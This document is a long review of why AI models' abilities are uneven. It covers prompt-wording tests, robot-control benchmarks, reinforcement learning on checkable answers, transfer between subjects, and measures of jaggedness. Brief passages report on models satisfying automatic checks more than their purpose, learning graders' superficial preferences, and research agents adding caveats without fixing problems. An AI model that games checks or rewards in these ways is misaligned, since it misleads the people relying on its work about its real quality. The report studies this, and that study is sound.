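The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, shows how a model can answer correctly without treating the car as essential. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to 1, or 0.9 on the logarithmic scale that Li and colleagues used. Asking about a car wash instead lowered the score by about 2.5, to −1.6, or roughly 5 to 1 for driving. When Wunderlich asked for a written reason, the same model chose driving in only one of ten runs, so its success depends on how the question is asked.

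Li and colleagues also changed either the distance or the goal in the question. Changing the distance had 1.2 to 38 times the effect of changing the goal, depending on the model and the replacement wording, so they treat this result as qualitative.

Li and colleagues tested ten more recent models on 100 everyday choices, each written in two versions that differ by a few words, so that a hidden requirement applies in only one. Somebody going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, can walk. Both versions are necessary because a model that always chose to drive would pass the original question. For models available only through their developers' services, they used the July 2026 versions. When the requirement applied, the models respected it in 80% to 100% of answers. The average fell to 73% where an object had to be at the destination, and only 46% of answers recommended driving across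 the street to have new tyres fitted. Claude Opus 4.6 respected every requirement that applied, but also acted on 18% of those that didn't, compared with 10% for people.

Models still gave mixed answers to the original question in 2026. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving. The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) had a model write down its task before answering. In one set of 20 trials, the model was right all 17 times it described the task as moving the car and wrong all three times it described it as moving the person. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same method gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score in 100 trials, but only 0% to 30% when it was part of a long set of instructions for a commercial product. The model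 evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not always use it.

These tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a perfect score from those models would be hard to interpret, because the question went viral and explanations of the answer are now common in text. Less famous variants, such as the one about tyres, are better tests.

### A model trained only on puzzle solutions

Nobody knows exactly how often each pattern appears in the training text of a commercial model. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model on data he generated himself. The model learned the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million training "sentences" from random boards, each listing the starting board in 16 tokens and then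 the moves a conventional program made to solve it.

The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards. It could not have memorised them, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But it failed on a board one move from the solution. Given a board that was already solved, it made several moves and then tried an impossible one. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

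Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million training boards would probably contain none. This experiment separates rarity from difficulty better than the ciphers do, because the rare boards are the easiest.

The model's training text contained the final move of the puzzle about a million times, because every solution passes through a board one move from the end. But such a board almost never appeared at the start of a sentence. The model's skill depended on where a position appeared in the text, whereas a person who had learned the puzzle would recognise the position anywhere.

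Bhatia's model was trained on only one task, with one source of data. A large language model is trained on text that expresses the same idea in many forms, which should make its knowledge less dependent on format. The experiment shows that next-word training can produce this kind of gap, but not how many failures of commercial models have the same cause.

### What text leaves out

Some weaknesses involve skills that people hardly write down at all, so rarity can't explain them. A recipe may say to knead dough until it is smooth, but bakers judge by feel when to stop. McCoy and colleagues list lack of embodiment among the likely effects of learning from text. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) quotes the roboticist Karol Hausman, who says that even picking up a Coke can is very difficult for robots. Developers usually teach such skills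 by means other than text. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes people remotely operating a robot through a task hundreds of times to provide training examples.

Training on text still helps robots. In 2023 Google took a model trained on web text and images and trained it further to produce robot movements. When asked to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it moved the can to her photograph, although she did not appear in its robot data. Gwern argued that transfer had gone mainly in this direction, since robotics had benefited greatly from models trained without a body, while training on robot data had not improved performance on other tasks.

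If text leaves out bodily skill, language models that control a robot should do well on tasks that depend on written knowledge and badly on tasks that depend on touch and grip. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera. Each model had five practice episodes per task, could keep the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes.

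GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it.

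These results broadly fit the prediction, with some complications. Astra also had a perfect score at fitting a part onto a cart, which needs accurate movement. All nine models walked the robot to its goal without moving a package, but a separate controller kept it balanced. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The models had also learned from images and reinforcement learning, and had practised each task, so their successes don't show what models can learn from text alone.

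Comparing GPT-6 Astra with specialised robot models gives better evidence. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but did poorly on precise handling. The best specialised models were more precise but did poorly when the meaning of a task changed. Astra briefly had the highest average, though adding a few more precision tasks might have put another model first.

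Whole jobs are harder still. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a November 2026 test of 16 complete workflows in simulated workplaces such as cafés and warehouses. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of them when it controlled free-moving grippers, but none of the nine models finished any when they controlled a robot's body and arms, so controlling the body was an obstacle in addition to knowing the steps.

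Some of the difficulty comes from the control software rather than from a lack of skill in the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which a language model used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. New control software let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model then went from 5 successes in 10 attempts to 10 in 10, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

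## What training on checkable answers produces

After pre-training, developers can train a model on problems whose answers a program can check. This makes the model more likely to give answers that the program marks as right, even if nobody has written anything similar. Such training covers a narrower range of tasks than pre-training, because a program can check a sum or a piece of code but not a eulogy. It also lets researchers test directly whether training on some tasks improves performance on others, which they cannot do from benchmark scores alone.

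### How the method works

Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the standard deviation of the marks. The result is the answer's advantage.
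4. The software adjusts the network to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

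| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Average size of the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this wastes the hardest questions, which a model most needs to learn from. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, eight attempts include at least one success 57% of the time. At a 1% chance this falls to 8%, and at 0.1% to less than 1%. More attempts help but use more computing power. With 64 attempts, a question with a 1% chance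 produces at least one success 47% of the time.

The marking program depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses three kinds. In mathematics, the program finds the final answer and compares it with the correct one. In coding, it runs the model's code on a set of test cases and gives a mark of 1 only if the code passes them all. A correct science answer can be worded in many ways, so a small language model compares the model's answer with a reference answer.

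Even a program that grades answers reliably may not measure what developers want. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions by searching documents. A program can score the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer, but this can reward a wrong extract that contains some of the right words. In mathematics, the score is closer to what developers want, because the final answer is usually most of what matters.

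Training on checkable answers should therefore improve ability fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check and that the model already gets right some of the time. Other abilities can improve only through transfer from these tasks.

### From mathematics to other work

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other tasks. Gains transferred more in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. To test this directly, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, both ways on the same mathematics problems. Each score below is an average of four tests.

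| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Much of the gain of about 21 points in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, so the average makes the transfer look broader than it was. Scores on the other three tests, in coding, science and medicine, rose by an average of 9.5 points, and medicine by only 2.6. The model trained by imitation also scored 68.6% on the planning test, although it became worse at coding and medicine. The original 10.7% may therefore reflect how the untrained model presented its answers more than how well it could plan.

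Imitation probably did more damage on other tasks because it pushes a model towards another model's way of writing. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model wrote itself, and Huan and colleagues found that it changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found strong transfer from mathematics to coding. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model from the same family, on 5,000 competition problems. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems included almost no programming.

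Training the same model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with its answers scored by a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), raised its HumanEval score to 82.3%, almost as much as mathematics training did. On MATH500, a benchmark of competition problems, its score rose from 71.6% to 79.2% after chat training and to 79.8% after mathematics training. Mathematics training had a clearer lead only on the hardest problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%.

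If practice at chat improves a model's mathematics about as much as practice at mathematics does, probably neither taught the model much mathematics. Both seem to have helped it use mathematical ability it already had. Better formatting can't explain the gains on MATH500, because only 1.8% of answers were wrongly formatted before training, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

### Abilities that need their own practice

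Some abilities hardly improve without direct practice. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions from one of four subjects at a time and tested it on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Subject of training | Mathematics test | Science test | Puzzle test | Logic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +3.8 | +9.0 |
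| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +3.4 | +76.6 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +26.7 | +12.8 |

Every kind of training raised mathematics scores by a similar amount. Logic scores rose from 21% to 98% with logic training, but only to between 26% and 33% with other kinds of training.

The contrast is real, but the table probably exaggerates both sides of it. The mathematics test was again MATH500, and the model started at about 40%, but Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same untrained model in a different set-up. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to give answers in a form the program could mark. The problem is clearer on the science test, which offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at around 10% and reached only about 20% after practice in mathematics. Because that is still below the level of guessing, the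 gain is poor evidence of scientific reasoning.

The logic test has the opposite problem, because its questions and those in the logic training are all puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A score of 98% shows that the model mastered this kind of puzzle, but not that it mastered logic in general.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar division with a wider range of tests. They trained models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each of six subjects. Scores in mathematics, coding and science improved readily with training in other subjects. Scores in logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output improved mainly with training in the same subject. Even within mathematics and coding, training in other subjects improved scores less on the harder tests.

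Cheng and colleagues found a wide gap on Zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to fill in a grid. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored at most 1.0 out of 100. Cheng and colleagues' model, which was trained on all six subjects, including Zebra puzzles, scored 39.4.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the division to pre-training, because mathematics, code and science are common in the text these models learned from. This explanation fits the evidence that language models do better at common tasks, but Cheng and colleagues inferred how common each subject was instead of measuring it.

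Training on mathematics may also improve performance in other subjects less than its popularity among developers suggests. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that practice with tables raised accuracy at predicting program output by 14.6 points, while the same amount of mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the least transferable of their six subjects. In tests with images, *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on geometry transferred least of six categories and made some other results worse. Training can teach a model to default to a strategy that works in one subject but fails in another.

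Training on one subject can also undo training on another. In the four-subject study, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. Training on mathematics first raised the score to 40.8%, but training on mathematics afterwards lowered it to 25.4%. Mixing the subjects avoids most of this loss. Cheng and colleagues found that mixed training did about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. A developer can therefore raise many abilities at once, even when training one does little to improve the others.

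### New ability or greater reliability

If almost any practice improves a model's mathematics, perhaps the model could already solve the problems, but unreliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

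Training can raise a model's pass@1 (the share of problems it solves in one attempt) while lowering its pass@128 (the share it solves at least once in 128 attempts). Suppose training raises the chance of solving problem A from 30% to 90% but lowers the chance of solving problem B from 2% to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages 50% because it never solves B.

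Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before training than after. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

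Newer evidence is mostly consistent with earlier findings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 published models, all trained on competition mathematics, with the reasoning models they started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer within the length limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five still counted as such after Yang sampled new answers or read the solutions.

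The same study contains good evidence of transfer. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model nearly always finished its answers within the length limit used in training, so learning to be brief could not explain much of any improvement. Reliability on physics rose in all 16, by about 3 points on average, although few if any of these models had practised much physics. The gain is modest, but less open to the objection about formatting than the larger gains in the earlier studies.

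The crossover does not always appear. Cheng and colleagues reproduced it on competition mathematics with their 7-billion-parameter model, but their 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original version however many attempts they allowed. Both trained models solved Zebra puzzles that the original models had not solved within the same number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training gave a model that could search documents no new ability in pure reasoning. On questions that needed a chain of searches, each depending on the last, training produced a small net gain in the number the model could solve.

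Chains of steps also show why reliability and new ability are hard to separate. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. At 90% reliability per step, the chance of finishing is less than one in a billion, so even thousands of attempts would not help. If training raises reliability to 99%, the chance becomes 13%. Tests of single steps would seem to show that training had only made an existing ability more reliable, while tests of the whole task would seem to show that it had created a new one.

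Models can also learn to solve some questions that they previously always got wrong. Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem to find the hardest ones their models could solve and some just beyond their reach. In each of three rounds, they trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, while standard training lowered it by 0.5. The new ability came at least partly from the teacher, so the result supports Yue and colleagues' account of the standard method. But it also shows that a small number of examples can be enough to extend the range of problems a model can solve.

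All these experiments used fairly short training on models of up to 32 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen family. They show how the method works at that scale, but they don't establish a limit on what the leading models can discover with much longer training.

### Length of tasks in different fields

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared the leading models of early 2025 across several fields, using benchmarks and data on Tesla's driving software.

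In software, mathematics contests and science questions, time horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which put computer use about two years behind at four months per doubling. The horizon for driving doubled only about every 20 months, so it grew about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 8-fold for a field that doubles every four months.

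The fast growth in software and mathematics fits the prediction about checkable answers, but other parts of the comparison fit less well. A program can also check most computer tasks, yet horizons on those tasks were very short. Clumsy tools may be part of the reason, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on one of the two benchmarks. However, models also did badly on the other benchmark, where they could read the page as text. Driving software has progressed slowly too, but it is a different kind of system from a language model, so its progress is weak evidence about how language models learn.

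The comparison also leaves out the work that matters most for testing the prediction. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so reinforcement learning can easily improve performance on them. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, are mostly absent. METR also calls its estimates noisy, and it had only one or two benchmarks for some fields.

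METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, still relies on the 2025 comparison for differences between fields. It measures newer models mainly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also reports a more direct result, that AI agents perform substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The prediction implies such a drop if models have learned to satisfy the checks more than the purpose behind them. But judging work as a whole is also a stricter test, and a person's work might lose marks too.

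### Graders and written marking schemes

Developers are no longer limited to work that a simple program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the single right answer with a rubric, a written marking scheme for each question. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer, and another language model marked the trained model's answers against them. In one version, the reward is

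*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ ÷ Σ *w*ⱼ, summed over all the criteria *j*,

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential points had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common error 0.9. Suppose a medical answer has to meet one criterion of each kind and misses only the important one. Its reward is 2.2 ÷ 2.9, or 0.76.

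Partial marks also help when a model always gets a question wrong. Eight incomplete answers may all fail a right-or-wrong test, but if some meet more criteria than others, their rewards differ and the model can learn from them.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter model on medical conversations held out of training. The model scored 23.9% after training with a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the grader was also given a reference answer. It scored 35.9% with the best rubric version, in which the grader read all the criteria and gave one overall rating, without fixed weights. The test used rubrics written by doctors, which may favour a model trained with rubrics. But rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, where this advantage would not apply.

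A reward model can extend training further, since it doesn't need a reference answer or a list of criteria. Yin and colleagues tested their models on open-ended requests, using a language model to judge each reply against one from another model. The untrained model won 4.3% of the comparisons, adjusted for length. Training on mathematics with a checking program raised this to 29.9%, and training on chat requests with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. A published model that used 46 times as many questions with checkable answers reached 30.3%, so more training of the same kind did not close the gap.

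Studies disagree about how well combining the methods works. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which using checkable rewards for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone. Yin and colleagues found a small trade-off. When half the training was mathematics and half was chat, marking the mathematics with a program instead of the reward model raised the MATH500 score from 78.6% to 81.0% but lowered the win rate on open-ended requests from 54.0% to 46.5%.

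Graders have weaknesses that a calculator does not. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models can learn superficial preferences, for instance for longer answers, and a model trained to score well with a grader may pick these up. Graders widen the range of abilities developers can train, but the results will depend on how accurately each grader scores the work.

### Broad transfer or one field at a time

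The results of these experiments are mixed on Epoch AI's question of whether models improve through one deep ability or many separate ones. Mathematics practice helps with coding and physics, and chat practice helps with mathematics, which suggests that these tasks share something. But models improved much more at logic puzzles, tables and open-ended conversation when they practiced them directly.

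The gains spread too unevenly for a single ability to explain them. If training mainly strengthened one general ability, practice in mathematics should have helped with logic puzzles about as much as with other reasoning tasks of similar difficulty. But fully separate abilities would not explain why unrelated practice also improves performance, even where formatting explains little of the improvement.

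Two kinds of improvement could explain both patterns. A model can learn habits that help with many tasks, such as working through a problem fully and finishing on time. These habits help most when the model already has the necessary knowledge from pre-training. A model can also learn a procedure for a particular kind of problem, which transfers much less to other kinds. Shared habits could contribute to a general factor across models, but training models on different kinds of problem could weaken it, as Krakauer suspects has happened.

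So far, abilities that are weak after pre-training mostly seem to need their own training, at least in the small models these studies used. Progress could still be fast, because mixed training lets developers add many kinds of task at once. But if transfer stays limited, they will have to find suitable questions and a reliable way to grade answers for each new kind of work.

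## Uneven ability and the meaning of "human-level"

If developers have to train many abilities separately, models will probably reach human level at different times on different tasks. This makes "human-level" ambiguous, because it could describe a model's average ability, its weakest ability or its ability at a particular job. A model may reach one of these levels years before another.

### The human yardstick

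Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the word "jagged" to a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, which described a "jagged frontier" between the office tasks that AI could do and those it could not. According to Morris and colleagues, this frontier did not match how hard the tasks seemed to people. In 2024 Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves and called their abilities "jagged intelligence". In a post that The Indian Express quotes, he wrote that "by human standards" some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, and that "it's not always obvious which is which".

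The phrase "by human standards" is essential to the definition, as an example with invented success rates shows.

| Task | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 95% |
| C | 40% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 80% |

The tasks are in order from easiest to hardest for the person, so the person's success falls steadily. The model's success goes from 40% to 95%, then to 20% and 80%, so the model looks jagged. If we list the tasks in the model's order of difficulty instead (B, D, A, C), the model's success falls steadily from 95% to 20%, while the person's goes from 80% to 10%, then to 95% and 40%. The person then looks jagged, although their success rates on each task are the same as before.

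The human order of difficulty is still useful because people designed jobs, exams and safety rules around human abilities. People also use it to judge what others can do. Someone who has watched a colleague solve equations can safely assume that the colleague can read a clock, but the same assumption about a model may be wrong. Karpathy attributed the difference to human abilities being highly correlated and improving together from birth to adulthood. Correlation can't be the whole explanation, since benchmark scores correlate even more strongly across models than test scores do across people. People can guess what a colleague will find easy because they and the colleague find mostly the same tasks easy or hard.

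Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure jaggedness that makes the human comparison explicit. For each task, they calculate

*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ standard deviation of human scores,

and limit the result to the range from −3 to 3, so that one extreme ability cannot dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values. It is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. They illustrate it with two of Google's models on a mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

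| Model | *z* in mathematics | *z* in visual puzzles | Average *z* | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Much of the newer model's drop in jaggedness was almost inevitable. The mathematics contest has only 15 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 14.25. A perfect score would give a *z* of 2.50, so the mathematics score had little room to rise, and progress on the puzzles was bound to narrow the gap. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have a jaggedness of 0.47, because human averages and spreads differ between the tests.

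The index also depends on which people the model is compared with. The mathematics average comes from contest entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its index from 1.50 to about 2.0. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method, and a serious estimate would need many more tasks and a consistent comparison group.

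### The generality of one agent

A general factor describes differences between members of a group, so it cannot show how general one model is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure that needs only one agent's results and the difficulty of each task. By this measure, an agent is fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

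Let ψ(*h*) be the agent's average success, from 0 to 1, on tasks of difficulty *h*. The measure then has four parts:

- Capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.
- The moment, *M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*, gives more weight to success on harder tasks.
- Spread is *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²).
- Generality is 1 ÷ *S*.

The next table applies these formulas to four imaginary agents, on tasks whose difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

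| What the agent solves | Capability | *M* | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 |
| Everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The top three agents have the same capability but very different spreads. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty could be a specialist, such as one that solves every verbal task and no spatial ones. The spread shows this unevenness even if nobody has sorted the tasks into verbal and spatial. The agent in the last row is weak but completely general, like an assistant that can do a wide range of simple tasks but nothing harder.

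Under this measure, a single score is enough when agents have a spread of 0. Of two such agents, the one with higher capability solves everything the other solves, so capability alone describes them completely. As spread grows, capability becomes a worse predictor of which tasks an agent will fail.

Generality in this sense differs from a general factor. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 maze puzzles, no factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in scores, yet some individuals were very general. They also found no sign that more capable people were less general, as the correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for a test of continuing letter series.

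The letter series are especially relevant to the yardstick problem because their difficulty was defined by a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity, not by how people performed. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall, but they were less general than most of the 48 people who took the test. They solved some hard series that fitted their pattern and failed easy ones that didn't. So human ability was fairly even on this test, even though the difficulty measure wasn't based on human performance. On a different test, however, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

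The method's weakness is that its results depend on how researchers measure difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify flowers, changing the measure of difficulty changed which program ranked as the most general. For tasks such as writing a business plan or repairing a large program, researchers have no accepted measure of difficulty that is independent of people. If they use human difficulty for these tasks, they are again using people as the standard.

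The formula for spread also matters. Dhar and colleagues adopt the idea but calculate spread as how much the difficulty of the tasks an agent solves varies around its average. Their version gives the same spread to an agent that solves only the easier half of the tasks and one that solves only the harder half, so it loses the distinction the original measure was meant to make.

### The leading models in late 2026

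Mollick popularised the phrase "Jagged AGI" in April 2025. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he described models that were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable that people often needed expertise to find out where to trust them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), he defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, which leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. By this standard, he judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI.

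In one test, Mollick had the model find an open question in entrepreneurship research and write a paper on it. The paper estimated that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, without a comparable rise in later business activity. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything.

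Mollick also asked for a website that recreated the poet W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He concluded that the remaining gaps were now lapses of taste and judgment, which are harder to describe than the earlier simple errors and invented facts.

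This is one experienced user's opinion of a few tasks he picked. Mollick admits that he sometimes couldn't tell poor taste from a vague request, and nobody has fully checked the research paper. Still, the examples are informative because each project combines several abilities, and the model showed the same weakness in more than one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures unevenness on a larger scale, using the work the company's researchers give to coding agents. The table below includes two more figures from the same research, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

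| Kind of work | Estimated share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI calls this pattern jagged, but the figures alone don't show jaggedness in Morris and colleagues' sense, because people would probably also find it easier to watch a training run than to write the code that serves a model to millions of users. To show that agents have an unusual profile, OpenAI would need to know how often engineers complete the same assignments. The figures still show which research tasks agents can take over, and that matters for forecasts whether or not people find the same tasks hard.

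Judgment seems to be a weak point in research too. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from mid-2026, describes an experiment based on two unpublished papers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of each paper. The original researchers then reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else. The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers may have been harsher than usual because they knew the work was done by AI.

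OpenAI's staff give people most of the credit for ideas, though less than before. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers working on pre-training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

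Leading models also have different strengths. dientuungdung.vn's *OpenAI tuyên bố kỷ nguyên AGI với GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, against 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, against 65.0% for the Claude model.

### Whether the gaps are closing or moving

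ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast a gap between people and AI can close. When Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its game-like environments, while leading models scored under 1%. A month later, Chollet told The Indian Express that AI "does not have general intelligence" but "a lot of different skills". In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. dientuungdung.vn gives 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard for efficient play on 96% of the levels. Such scores can depend on the software that connects a model to a test, as they did when a language model controlled robot arms.

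A rise from under 1% to 99.9% in six months is still remarkable. It shows that a gap between people and machines on a well-designed test is poor evidence that the gap will last. It does not refute Chollet's description of AI as many separate skills, because learning to explore unfamiliar games could be one more skill.

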